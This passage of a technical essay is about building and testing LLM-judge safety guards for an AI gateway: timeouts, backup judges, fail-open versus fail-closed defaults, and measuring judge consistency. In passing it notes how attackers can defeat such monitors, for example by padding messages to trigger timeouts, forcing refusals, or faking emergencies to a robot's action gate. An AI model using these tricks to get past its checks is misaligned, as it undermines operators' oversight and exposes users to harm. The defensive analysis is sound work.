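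While the circuit is open, the gateway has no verdict even on requests that the judge could have handled. An attacker may be able to exploit this if the breaker counts malformed replies or refusals as failures, because one user can open it by repeatedly sending messages that cause them. If the gateway also fails open, everyone's requests then go through unchecked, including the attacker's. It is safer to count only failures that come from the service, and to open the circuit only when they affect several customers' requests, since one person can also cause timeouts with long messages.

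Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because these put the system into a second mode that is hard to test and can slow its recovery. Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket, an allowance that retries use up. When the allowance is gone, retries continue only at a fixed rate, while first attempts are not limited.

LiteLLM applies a similar cutoff to each model deployment, so repeated judge failures can take the judge's deployment out of service for a time. If the main model uses the same deployment, a fault in the guard can stop the assistant from answering. Giving the judge its own deployment avoids this.

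A concurrency limit caps the number of calls in progress so that slow calls can't pile up and use all the gateway's memory or connections. In an example from *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service has room for 1,000 requests at a time and normally uses 100 of those places. Then 5% of its requests stop finishing, and each holds its place until a 100-second deadline. These requests would need 5,000 places, so about 80% of all requests fail. The limit also has to leave room for slow periods. The gateway receives 1.2 requests a second on average. If each call takes about a second, roughly one is in progress at any time, but if every request uses its full 9.6 seconds, the number rises to 11. A limit of 5 would be ample on an ordinary day but would turn away many requests during a slowdown, including some that the judge would have answered. Google also suggests capping each client's share,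 for instance to 25%, so that a single customer can't occupy every place.

If a call takes unusually long, the gateway can send a duplicate, also called a hedged request, before the timeout. It uses whichever reply arrives first and cancels the other call. Sending the duplicate at the usual 95th-percentile response time adds calls for 5% of requests, about 5,000 a day. This helps when the delay comes from one busy server, but not when the message itself is slow to judge. If the provider slows down so much that most calls exceed that threshold, duplicates nearly double its load, so they also need a cap.

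Taking the first reply from a judge can also bias the result. Suppose the judge blocks an item half the time but writes a longer `reason` when it does, so replies that allow the item arrive sooner. If the gateway sends two calls at once and uses the first reply, it blocks the item only when both replies are blocks, which happens 25% of the time. Starting the second call later reduces the bias, and a short limit on `reason` reduces it further.

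### A second judge for when the first is down

If every call to the main judge fails, the gateway could ask a different one. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains why Amazon almost never switches to another mechanism in an emergency. Around 2001, its shopping site read delivery times from caches, and a web server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the direct queries locked up the database. The whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped because they relied on the same database. Without the backup, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

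A backup judge can fail in the same way if its account has a low rate limit, because it suddenly receives every request during an outage. It may also go down together with the main judge. Keyhole Software's *How to Prevent Retry Storms with Responsible Client-Side Retry Policies* (2025) describes an AWS outage in October 2025, when an update to one database service disrupted network address lookups and the problem spread to many applications. Park and colleagues ran all four of their judges on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosting models. Switching between those four would help if one model failed but not if Bedrock did. Models from different companies may also run in the same cloud, so operators have to find out where each one runs.

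The backup will also judge differently than the main judge. A one-hour outage at the gateway would affect about 4,167 requests, of which 42 break the policy. The table applies the four models' error rates on the same policy in the PolicyGuard test to these requests, and its last column counts each missed violation as 20 false blocks.

| Judge during the hour | Violations missed | Harmless requests blocked | Cost |
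|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (the main judge) | 1 | 125 | 155 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 74 | 188 |
| Ministral 8B | 4 | 260 | 346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 606 | 905 |
| None, fail open | 42 | 0 | 833 |
| None, fail closed | 0 | 4,125 | 4,125 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a good backup, although it misses about four times as many violations as the main judge. Llama 3.1 8B would do slightly worse than letting everything through. This comparison depends on how harmful a miss is assumed to be. These models returned labels, but a backup that returns scores would also need its own threshold.

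A keyword filter needs no provider, but it can be a dangerous substitute for a judge. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software that sorts patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. An early version used a keyword matcher whenever no model was configured. On test messages, the matcher caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere removed it, reasoning that nobody will triage a patient whom the system has already triaged. Without a working model, the software now returns an error telling staff to assess the patient themselves and adds nothing to the queue.

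KinyaMed provides limited evidence about guards. It uses a small classifier instead of a language-model judge, and nobody has used it with patients. Bayizere marks the matcher's exact error rates as not reproducible because the project never saved the script behind them. A useful idea in the later design is that fixed rules may raise a case's urgency but never lower it, though the list of rules is still empty because no clinician has approved one. During an outage, a keyword filter at the gateway could block a message that contains a card number. If the filter finds nothing, the gateway should still treat the message as one without a usable verdict.

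Backup code seldom runs, so its faults can stay hidden until an outage. The backup model may reject temperature 0, or its prompt may lack a rule that the company added to the main policy last month. A successful reply doesn't prove that a backup works. In the KinyaMed project, a model that had lost its tokenizer files loaded without an error and returned well-formed probabilities for text it couldn't correctly split into tokens.

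Amazon's remedy is to use the backup all the time, so that switching to it is no longer an emergency measure. The gateway could send a random 2% of its requests to the backup every day and act on its verdicts. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the backup, the gateway would miss about two more violations a day. The operators could avoid the extra misses by calling both judges on those requests and acting on the main judge's verdict, but that would test only the backup's replies, not the code that switches to it.

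### Verdicts that arrive after the effect

While the gateway holds each request, a slow verdict only delays the answer. It is riskier when the guard runs alongside the main model or checks an answer as the customer reads it. If the assistant writes 50 tokens a second, the customer has seen about 33 tokens when a verdict arrives at PolicyGuard's median time, 120 at its 95th percentile, and 480 if the judge needs all 9.6 seconds. LiteLLM cuts off the stream when the verdict is bad, but by then the customer may have read the sister's address, which takes perhaps 15 tokens.

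A guard that checks the request can run alongside the main model and hold back the answer until the verdict arrives, so the customer waits only as long as the slower of the two. To check the answer, the guard either waits for the whole text or checks and releases it in pieces. Judging a 500-token answer in pieces of 100 tokens takes five calls. If 1% of calls return no usable verdict, 4.9% of such answers will hit at least one failure. A forbidden passage may also run across two pieces, so each call after the first has to include some of the earlier text.

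An agent's tool calls with side effects, such as sending email, should also wait for the verdict. Otherwise each retry gives the agent more time to act without one.

Google recommends cancelling work that nobody is waiting for, which normally includes a judge call that has passed its deadline. But if the guard fails open, it can be useful to let the last call finish in the background. If a "block" verdict arrives after 12 seconds, the email has already been sent, but the operators can still stop the agent before its next step or warn the recipient. If the guard fails closed, a late "allow" can't undo the block, but the gateway can store the verdict and use it if the customer sends the same message again.

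## What to do when there is no usable verdict

After three failed attempts, the gateway has no score to compare with 70, and the customer is still waiting. The gateway can allow the request, block it, hold it for human review, or let the assistant answer with fewer tools and less data than usual. This choice usually affects a small share of requests, but during an outage it affects all of them.

### When blocking costs less than allowing

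Let *h* be the chance that a request breaks the policy, given that no verdict came. On average, letting such a request through costs *h* times the cost of a miss, and blocking it costs (1 − *h*) times the cost of a false block. Blocking is therefore better when

*h* × cost of a miss > (1 − *h*) × cost of a false block.

The same comparison sets the threshold for a calibrated score. Here there is no score, so the operators have to estimate *h* from earlier failures.

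Suppose 1.5% of the gateway's calls, or 1,500 requests a day, yield no usable verdict, and that these failures are unrelated to content. Then 1% of the 1,500 break the policy, as in the rest of the traffic. Failing open lets through about 15 violations a day, and failing closed blocks about 1,485 harmless requests. Failing closed does less harm only if letting a violation through is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. If it is 20 times as bad, failing open does as much harm as 300 false blocks a day, compared with 1,485 for failing closed. If it is 100 times as bad, the two do almost the same harm.

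The harm from a false block or a miss depends on the situation. A customer whose request hits a random failure can resend it and will probably get an answer, so an occasional false block is a small nuisance, but during an outage the second try fails too. A miss does less harm when the main model would have refused the request anyway, and much more when the request leads to an irreversible action. One gateway may therefore need different defaults for a support question and a file deletion.

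### Failures that the content causes

Failures often depend on the content being judged. If violations are more likely than harmless requests to make the judge fail, *h* is higher than the base rate of 1%.

Content filters are an obvious cause of missing verdicts. A hosted judge often runs behind its provider's filter, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a default that removes medium- and high-severity content in four harmful categories from both prompts and the model's answers. The filter can therefore block the judge's call when the message contains a violent threat but let through a question about opening hours.

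Elhanafy (2025), a developer posting on Microsoft's support forum, built a medical agent on gpt-4.1 that was meant to recognise messages about self-harm and call certain tools. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the agent sometimes did not follow its instructions, and some runs ended as "incomplete". Elhanafy asked how to handle or disable the filter. One forum post is not enough to establish how often this happens or whether the filter was to blame, but a guard has the same weakness if it fails on the messages it is meant to catch.

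Attackers can also cause failures on purpose, for example with very long messages. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a conceptual design for protecting language models, lists causing delays among an attacker's goals.

The effect on *h* is easiest to see in odds. If *b* is the base rate of violations, *f*ᵥ the share of violations that yield no verdict and *f*ₕ the share of harmless requests that yield none, then

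*h*/(1 − *h*) = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *f*ᵥ/*f*ₕ.

At the gateway, one request in 100 is a violation. If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, blocking is the better choice when a violation is at least about five times as likely as a harmless request to leave the judge without a usable verdict.

The ratio probably differs a lot between kinds of failure. The following table uses an invented but plausible split of the 1,500 failures and counts each miss as 20 false blocks.

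| Failure | Requests per day | Violations among them | *h* | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts and service errors | 900 | 9 | 1% | **180** | 891 |
| Malformed replies | 400 | 20 | 5% | 400 | **380** |
| Refusals | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1,200 | **140** |
| All together | 1,500 | 89 | 6% | 1,780 | **1,411** |

If one default has to cover every kind of failure, failing closed is the better choice and costs 1,411 a day. Using a separate default for each kind costs 700 a day (180 + 380 + 140). The parser already returns a reason with each missing verdict, so separate defaults take little extra work.

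Retries raise *h* among the requests that still fail, because a second call fixes random failures but not those caused by the content. If retries produced usable verdicts for all 900 requests in the first row and none of the others, 80 of the remaining 600 would be violations, or 13%. An operator who assumed the 1% rate of ordinary traffic would choose the wrong default.

The rule itself can also change *h*. Suppose the gateway fails open on timeouts, and somebody discovers that padding a message with 50 pages of text always gets it through. Just 36 such messages a day would make failing closed the better choice for the whole first row. The operators can estimate *h* by having people label a sample of requests that yielded no verdict, but a sample collected while the guard failed closed gives little idea of what attackers will do once it fails open. The sample also has to be fairly large.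 With 15 violations among 300 labelled requests, the estimate is 5%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

### Holding the request or allowing less

A person can supply the missing verdict if there are few enough requests. At one minute each, the gateway's 1,500 daily failures would take 25 hours to review. The 200 refusals among them contain most of the violations and would take a little over three hours, which is manageable. An hour-long outage would leave 4,167 requests to review, which would take about 69 hours, so human review can't be the plan for an outage.

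It also matters whether the person reads what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes tests of a classifier model that reviews actions in place of the user, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. The classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifier in the comparison was working, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that falling back on a person makes a guard safer.

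Any queue for human review needs a default decision for requests that nobody answers in time. For example, when Claude Code runs unattended with its permission checks turned off, it denies the few calls that would still need a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The remaining option is to restrict what the assistant can do. Without a verdict, the gateway could pass the customer's question to the assistant but switch off its access to customer records. The assistant could still explain the returns policy, but it couldn't reveal the sister's address. Suppose every violation needs those records and one in ten harmless requests does. Of the 1,500 requests, no violation would succeed and about 149 harmless ones would go unanswered. The total harm would be 149, compared with 300 for failing open and 1,485 for failing closed. This reduction depends on those two assumptions.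 Hiding customer records wouldn't help enforce a rule against threats, for example.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a restricted set of actions for robots that take their plans from a language model. Its gate is deterministic software, with no model acting as judge. The gate checks each proposed action against a mission that the operator has signed, and rejects the action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, its information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking program throws an error. Because a robot that can do nothing may be dangerous, for instance if it is gripping someone's arm, the design approves a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A separate policy defines these actions and the conditions for each.

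The conditions matter because an attacker may want the emergency action. Some of Chepuri and Srivastava's attacks fake an emergency to make the robot stop, wait or return to base. In an early run, their gate accepted a return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery must be low. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. In 240 attack trials with two language models as planners, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions and the gate rejected all of them. Those trials tested the gate only while it was working, so they don't show how it behaves in an outage.

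Claude Code has a comparable setting that runs only tools the user has approved in advance. Its manual mode lets the agent read files without asking but requires approval for most other actions. Read-only access is a natural restriction for a coding agent whose judge is down, although reading can still do harm if the agent can also send what it reads over the network.

### What existing guards do

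LiteLLM's judge fails open. If the call fails or the verdict can't be parsed, LiteLLM logs a warning, records the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond` and returns the main model's answer to the caller. A verdict inside a code fence doesn't count as a failure, because the parser removes the fence. The `on_failure` setting, which defaults to `block`, applies only when the judge returns a score below the threshold, though a developer could easily take it to mean that the guard fails closed. None of the listed parameters changes what happens when the judge itself fails.

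Failing open is reasonable in LiteLLM's own example. The judge scores answers for helpfulness and tone, so a miss means that a customer reads a curt reply. A company that uses the same guard to enforce R4 gets the same default, although a miss there is much more serious.

API7 changed its default the other way. Its AISIX gateway passes text to outside moderation services, the operator's own scripts or built-in filters. Before version 0.11.0, the gateway let a request through if the outside service didn't respond. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway now returns error 422 unless the operator chooses to fail open, and requests and answers can have different settings. AISIX counts both a service that doesn't respond and content it can't decode as failed checks.

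The same upgrade can make an old configuration less strict. AISIX's keyword and personal-data filters used to ignore the `fail_open` setting, so a configuration file may still contain `fail_open: true` from when it had no effect. After the upgrade, a filter with this setting lets through requests that AISIX can't read. API7 advises operators to review these entries first.

When a filter is holding back a streamed answer and nothing in the stream is readable, AISIX fails closed and does not release the answer, whatever the setting. API7 reasons that letting a request skip a check is a different decision from releasing text that the guard has held back and never examined.

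Coding agents mostly fail closed. In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent can review actions that would cross the limits of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, reports that Codex denies the action if this review ends in a service error, a malformed reply or a timeout. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* (Finisky, 2026) quotes code in which Claude Code blocks the action if it can't parse the verdict, and gives the reason "Unparseable - blocking for safety". Both posts are second-hand accounts from April 2026, and the behaviour may have changed since.

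Anthropic has Claude Code switch to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If failures still count as blocks, a classifier outage triggers that switch after three actions. The drawback, Finisky notes, is that an unstable classifier keeps pushing people back into manual mode. Switching to manual approval suits a coding agent, because its user is often at the keyboard and a blocked command can wait, but not a support gateway, where the customer can't approve their own request.

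### How strict parsing would change PolicyGuard's results

PolicyGuard has the strictest written rule of these designs. It blocks the prompt if the judge takes longer than 10 seconds, the service returns any error, the reply is not valid JSON or the decision is not one of the permitted words. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a missed password is an irreversible leak, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

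The published false-block rate of 3.0% (17 of 559 harmless prompts) doesn't reflect this rule, because the fallback extraction step recovered verdicts from the 93 malformed replies among the 927 in the test.

Park and colleagues don't report how many of the 93 replies concerned harmless prompts. If those replies and the judge's mistakes were both spread evenly over the 559 harmless and 368 sensitive prompts, strict blocking would stop about 56 harmless prompts for bad JSON and another 15 for wrong verdicts. That is 71 of 559, or roughly 13%. The share of sensitive prompts caught would rise only from 96.5% to 96.8%. The rate of false blocks would stay at 3.0% if all 93 replies concerned sensitive prompts, and reach 19.7% if they all concerned harmless prompts that the judge had otherwise classified correctly.

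The estimate assumes that malformed replies are spread evenly across prompts. But about one in seven prompts in the full data set is an attempt to manipulate the judge, and these may be more likely than others to cause malformed replies. If so, strict blocking would add fewer false blocks than estimated.

At the gateway, the same calculation gives about 12,600 false blocks a day instead of 3,000, and three or four fewer misses. Strict blocking also changes which judge is best. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B returned valid JSON every time, so strict blocking adds no false blocks for them.

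| Judge | Replies that were not valid JSON | Daily cost with extraction | Daily cost with strict blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 10.0% | **3,700** | 13,300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 4,500 | **4,500** |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 8,300 | 8,300 |

The comparison uses the gateway's traffic and again counts a miss as 20 false blocks. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is the best of the three judges with extraction and easily the worst with strict blocking. A company that chose it for its 96.8% accuracy and then built the guard as designed would get a worse result than with a less accurate judge that always answers in the right format.

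Constrained decoding is a better first remedy than extracting JSON from a malformed reply, because extraction can pick up an object that an attacker wrote. Constrained decoding should also leave fewer malformed replies to block. Blocking on bad JSON is sensible when it affects one request in a thousand, but at one in ten it becomes the guard's main source of false blocks.

PolicyGuard's rule also covers authentication errors. If the company's key for the judge expires, no developer can send prompts to the coding assistant.

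### The case for each default

If the gateway failed closed when its key expired, the morning would be unpleasant, but somebody would replace the key within the hour. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for denying by default on similar grounds in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. A mistake in a system that grants access only on explicit permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that lists what to exclude tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. With an expired key, a gateway that fails open passes about 1,000 violations a day without giving any customer a reason to complain.

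An alert on missing verdicts weakens this argument, because the operators of a gateway that fails open can then learn of the expired key just as fast. But someone has to set up the alert, keep it working and respond to it, whereas blocked customers will complain without any setup.

Park and colleagues' argument from irreversible harm is strong for actions that can't be undone, such as leaking a password, sending an email or deleting a backup. It is weaker for a support chat, and in some services the risk of irreversible harm is a reason not to fail closed. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves and the judge's provider refuses to process the message, a guard that fails closed returns an error. This "false block" may be the worst outcome available, and the message needs to reach a person.

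The best argument for failing open is that violations are rare. When failures are random, 99 of every 100 blocked customers have done nothing wrong, and preventing one rude message does not plausibly justify blocking the other 99. Schwarz also warns that a high rate of false blocks can make an application unusable. A likely response is to switch the guard off, which removes its protection altogether.

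Supporters of failing open can also argue that the main model refuses some harmful requests without the guard. Those refusals don't help with a rule like R4, which a model can't guess without the policy.

An attacker who can make the judge fail gets a pass if the guard fails open and can cause a denial of service if it fails closed. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude denial-of-service attacks on the gate from their proofs. API7 points out that many agent programs resend the whole conversation with every request, so one old message that matches a rule keeps blocking everything after it. In a guard that fails closed, a message that makes the judge fail would do the same. AISIX can limit the check to the latest turn, which avoids this problem, but the guard then can't detect violations spread over several messages.

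The coding agents are right to fail closed for irreversible actions. The case for failing closed is also convincing for refusals, because their *h* is probably high. For a timeout in a support chat, blocking everyone and giving an unchecked request full access to customer data are both hard to justify by the numbers. A restricted answer is better than either where the application allows it.

### What to tell the user and what to record

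The message should distinguish a missing verdict from a decision to block, especially when an agent will read it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation of Codex's reviewer, Codex responds to an explicit denial by telling the main agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone is not proof that the action is unsafe. An agent that received the denial message after a timeout might abandon a legitimate task, and one that received a generic error after a denial might try the same thing with a different command.

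Codex also stops the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, so an agent can't keep proposing variations until one passes. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. A support gateway shouldn't offer customers this kind of override, because the guard is checking the customer's own request.

AISIX names the cause of a failure in its error message, for example `unscannable_body` for content it couldn't read. This helps developers inside a company, but on a public service it would reveal to an attacker which trick broke the check. Chepuri and Srivastava also treat reason codes as a possible leak. The gateway can log the precise cause and show customers a general message.

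The log should label blocks made without a verdict differently from those based on one. AISIX records both as `blocked` and puts the cause of the failure in a second field, `error_type`. If an operator charts only the first field, an outage will look like a sudden rise in violations. When AISIX fails open, it records only the first reason for a bypass in each request. A request can have both a bypass and a block if one check fails and another works.

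An empty failure field doesn't prove that the guard checked everything. AISIX runs no checks on files that callers upload through its file interface, and its records for those uploads don't show that the check was skipped. The gateway should therefore record each verdict as well as each failure, so that a request with neither can be identified as having bypassed the guard.

The table below gives rules for the example gateway when retries and any backup judge have failed. In this example, the assistant is assumed to be able to answer general questions without customer records.

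| Failure | Action | What the customer or agent reads | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, overload or service error | Answer without access to customer records | "I can't look up accounts right now, but I can help with general questions." | Error code or `timeout`, number of attempts, total wait |
| Bad credentials or invalid request | The same, and alert an operator at once | The same message | Error code, provider's error text, configuration version |
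| Malformed or cut-off reply | The same as for a timeout | The same message | Raw reply, the check that failed, schema version, token count |
| Refusal by the judge or its provider's filter | Block, and queue the message for a person | "We couldn't process this message automatically. A colleague will read it." | Refusal field, filter category, the person's decision |
| Refusal in the self-harm category | Pass to a person immediately | Crisis contacts, and a note that a person will reply | Filter category, time until a person replied |
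| Content that the guard can't decode | Block | "We couldn't read this file. Please paste the text." | File type, `unreadable` |
| Any failure before an irreversible action | Don't run the action | "The check didn't finish. This doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Don't try another route. Ask the user." | Proposed action, cause of the failure, `not run` |
| Any failure before an action in a fixed emergency set | Run it if its conditions hold | "Emergency action taken. Waiting for a person." | Action, conditions checked, their values |

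## Testing the judge before release and watching it in use

The table of failures and actions helps only if the gateway follows it, and a developer can't be sure from reading the code that a timeout really stops a file deletion. Before release, the operators should run seven tests:

1. Run the guard on labelled requests and count the misses and false blocks.
2. Send the same requests again, unchanged, and count the verdicts that differ.
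3. Repeat the call many more times for boundary items.
4. Reword the policy without changing its meaning, and check that the verdicts stay the same.
5. Make the policy stricter, then looser, and check that the right verdicts change.
6. Feed the parser a set of broken replies.
7. Replace the judge with a fake one that times out, returns errors or cuts its replies short, and check what the guard finally does.

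The parser and failure tests don't call a real judge, so developers can run them after every change to the code. The other tests cost money and labelling takes time, and the operators need to repeat them when the model, prompt or policy changes.

### How many labelled requests to collect

In the PolicyGuard test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 13 of 368 violations, or 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1% to 5.9%, so the same judge might miss 21 to 59 of the gateway's 1,000 violations a day.

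A guard can pass every item in a test and still fail in use. If it fails on 1% of items, the chance that it passes 300 independent items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate near 1%, and passing all of *n* items puts it near 3/*n*. With 99,000 harmless requests a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean 990 false blocks a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no blocks.

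Violations are harder to collect. At a base rate of 1%, the operators would have to label about 30,000 random requests to find 300 violations. They can save work by labelling more of the requests that score close to the threshold. Under the score distributions assumed earlier, a random 1,000 of the requests the gateway allowed contain fewer than one missed violation on average, while 1,000 that scored between 60 and 70 contain about 14. The operators then have to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. They still have to choose part of the sample at random, so that it can include violations with low scores.

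Two people should label each request independently. If they disagree, a wrong verdict may result from the policy rather than the judge, so the operators should mark the request as ambiguous and count it separately.

### Repeating the same call

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy. They sent each record three times with the same prompt at temperature 0 to measure the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changed. It ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The flagship GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 6.3%, so more capable models don't necessarily give more consistent verdicts.

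Three calls per item are enough to estimate the average over hundreds of items. When Weng and colleagues made six calls instead of three, the average moved by at most 0.4 percentage points. But three calls say little about any single item. If the judge gives its less common verdict with probability *p*, then *k* independent calls show at least one disagreement with probability

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

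| Calls per item | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The operators can call the judge three times on each of several hundred ordinary requests, and 20 times on each of about 50 boundary items. The two sets need separate figures because boundary items are rare in live traffic. Suppose a second call would change the verdict for 30% of requests that score between 60 and 80, which make up 6.3% of the gateway's traffic, and for 0.2% of the rest. The overall flip rate is then about 2.1%, or 2,100 requests a day.

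Other studies suggest roughly how many calls it takes to find a judge's usual answer. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 calls matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, while the less stable tasks needed 15. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which averages safety scores over repeated runs, found that stability improved fastest between one run and five. After ten runs, the score for a scenario was stable to within about one point out of 100. A guard that calls its judge only once doesn't get this stability, so its operators should report the single-call flip rate next to its accuracy, in line with Tamba's advice to report judge disagreement.

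### Why repeated calls don't count as extra items

If a judge is called 20 times on each of 15 requests and all 300 results are right, its error rate could still be well above 1%, because a judge that gets a request wrong once will usually get it wrong again. In the tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, repeated Qwen3 votes were nearly always right or wrong together. With errors this closely linked, the 300 results provide little more evidence than one result per request, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 18%.

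To calculate a confidence interval, a program can draw requests at random with replacement, keep all the calls for each request together, and recalculate the rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) resamples whole items this way, and one of its experiments used 428,032 test calls on only 152 items. Drawing individual calls instead would make the interval far too narrow. Near-copies cause the same problem, since ten versions of one customer's message provide little more information than one.

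### What chance-corrected agreement adds

When violations are rare, two runs can agree on nearly every request and still disagree about which ones to block. Suppose each run blocks 10 of 1,000 requests, and only one request is on both lists. The runs disagree on 18 requests and agree on 98.2%. If each had blocked 1% at random, they would have agreed on about 98.0%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

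κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.982 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found almost the same figures in a real test. When Command-A judged the safety of the same answers in six languages, its verdicts agreed 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that handles more than two sets of verdicts, was only 0.09.

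A low kappa can also exaggerate the problem, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when one label dominates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report raw agreement as well. For a guard, kappa is most useful as a warning that high agreement may mean little. The share of violations missed and the share of harmless requests blocked are better grounds for a decision, because these errors affect customers directly.

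Agreement between judges can also depend on the random seed. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three judges choose the best of five answers 100 times per question, changing only the seed. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, although half of the values lay between 0.40 and 0.47. They propose measuring reliability with McDonald's omega. It estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments comes from a stable underlying judgment, so a judge that is consistently wrong can still get a high omega.

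### Rewording the policy without changing its meaning

Suppose R4 prohibits customers from requesting another customer's personal data unless the other customer has consented. Rewriting R4 to begin with the exception ("If the other customer has consented, the request is permitted; otherwise, it is a violation") should not change any verdict.

Weng and colleagues tested three kinds of equivalent rewording. One changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. Another replaced words with synonyms of equal force, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The last moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared the old and new wordings on six points:

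- the strength of the obligation
- the behaviour it covers
- the exceptions
- who has to justify an action
- the default when in doubt
- how serious a risk must be

A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the others until every rewording passed.

Some verdicts would have changed on a rerun even with the old wording, so the table shows the rate at which verdicts changed after the rewording minus the flip rate between identical calls.

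| Judge | Records | Flip rate, identical calls | Excess flips, new grammar | Excess flips, synonyms | Excess flips, exception moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

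Moving an exception had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate was 9.1%, with a confidence interval from 3.2% to 14.6% on 200 records. Changing the grammar changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts, which is more than the 9.1% that the abstract gives as the maximum for any equivalent rewording.

In one record, an agent republished an article from a public-health website. People had labelled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard, and DeepSeek also labelled it safe in all three identical calls. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or its exception was moved, DeepSeek labelled the same behaviour unsafe because the agent had not checked the copyright.

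The subtraction may understate the effect of rewording for judges that often disagree with themselves. The study defines each record's reference verdict as the majority of the three identical calls. If a judge labels a record unsafe 90% of the time under either wording, two single calls disagree 18% of the time, but a single call disagrees with the majority of three other calls 12% of the time. If the study compared reworded verdicts with that majority, subtracting 18% would give −6% for a rewording that had no effect. This could explain some of the negative values for the two GPT models. Operators can avoid the problem by comparing one call under the old wording with one under the new.

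This test has to use the gateway's own policy, because a judge's results can change with the policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's average excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, the highest of the four smaller judges, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Even adding a note with a version number and review date changed 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, and 16 of the 21 changes were from safe to unsafe. Part of that is ordinary disagreement between identical calls, but a company should still keep such notes out of the text it sends to the judge.

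### Making the policy stricter or looser

A judge whose verdicts don't depend on the policy would pass the rewording test perfectly. Weng and colleagues therefore also switched each judge from a strict policy, which used "must not" and defaulted to unsafe, to a lenient one that favoured safe in borderline cases. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 were in the expected direction, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy.

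Checking only the direction in which verdicts change is too easy a test, however. The four smaller judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on records that people had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. Some of these changes may be right, because the study's policies differed from the standards those people used. But a judge that changes its verdict on two thirds of these records may be responding more to the policy's tone than to its content.

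The gateway's operators can make the test more precise by changing one rule and labelling the verdict each request should get under the new version. If they add the consent exception to R4, requests with recorded consent should go from blocked to allowed, and all other verdicts should stay the same. They should also test a stricter version, such as one that forbids even asking whether another person has an account.

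### Changing the content instead of the policy

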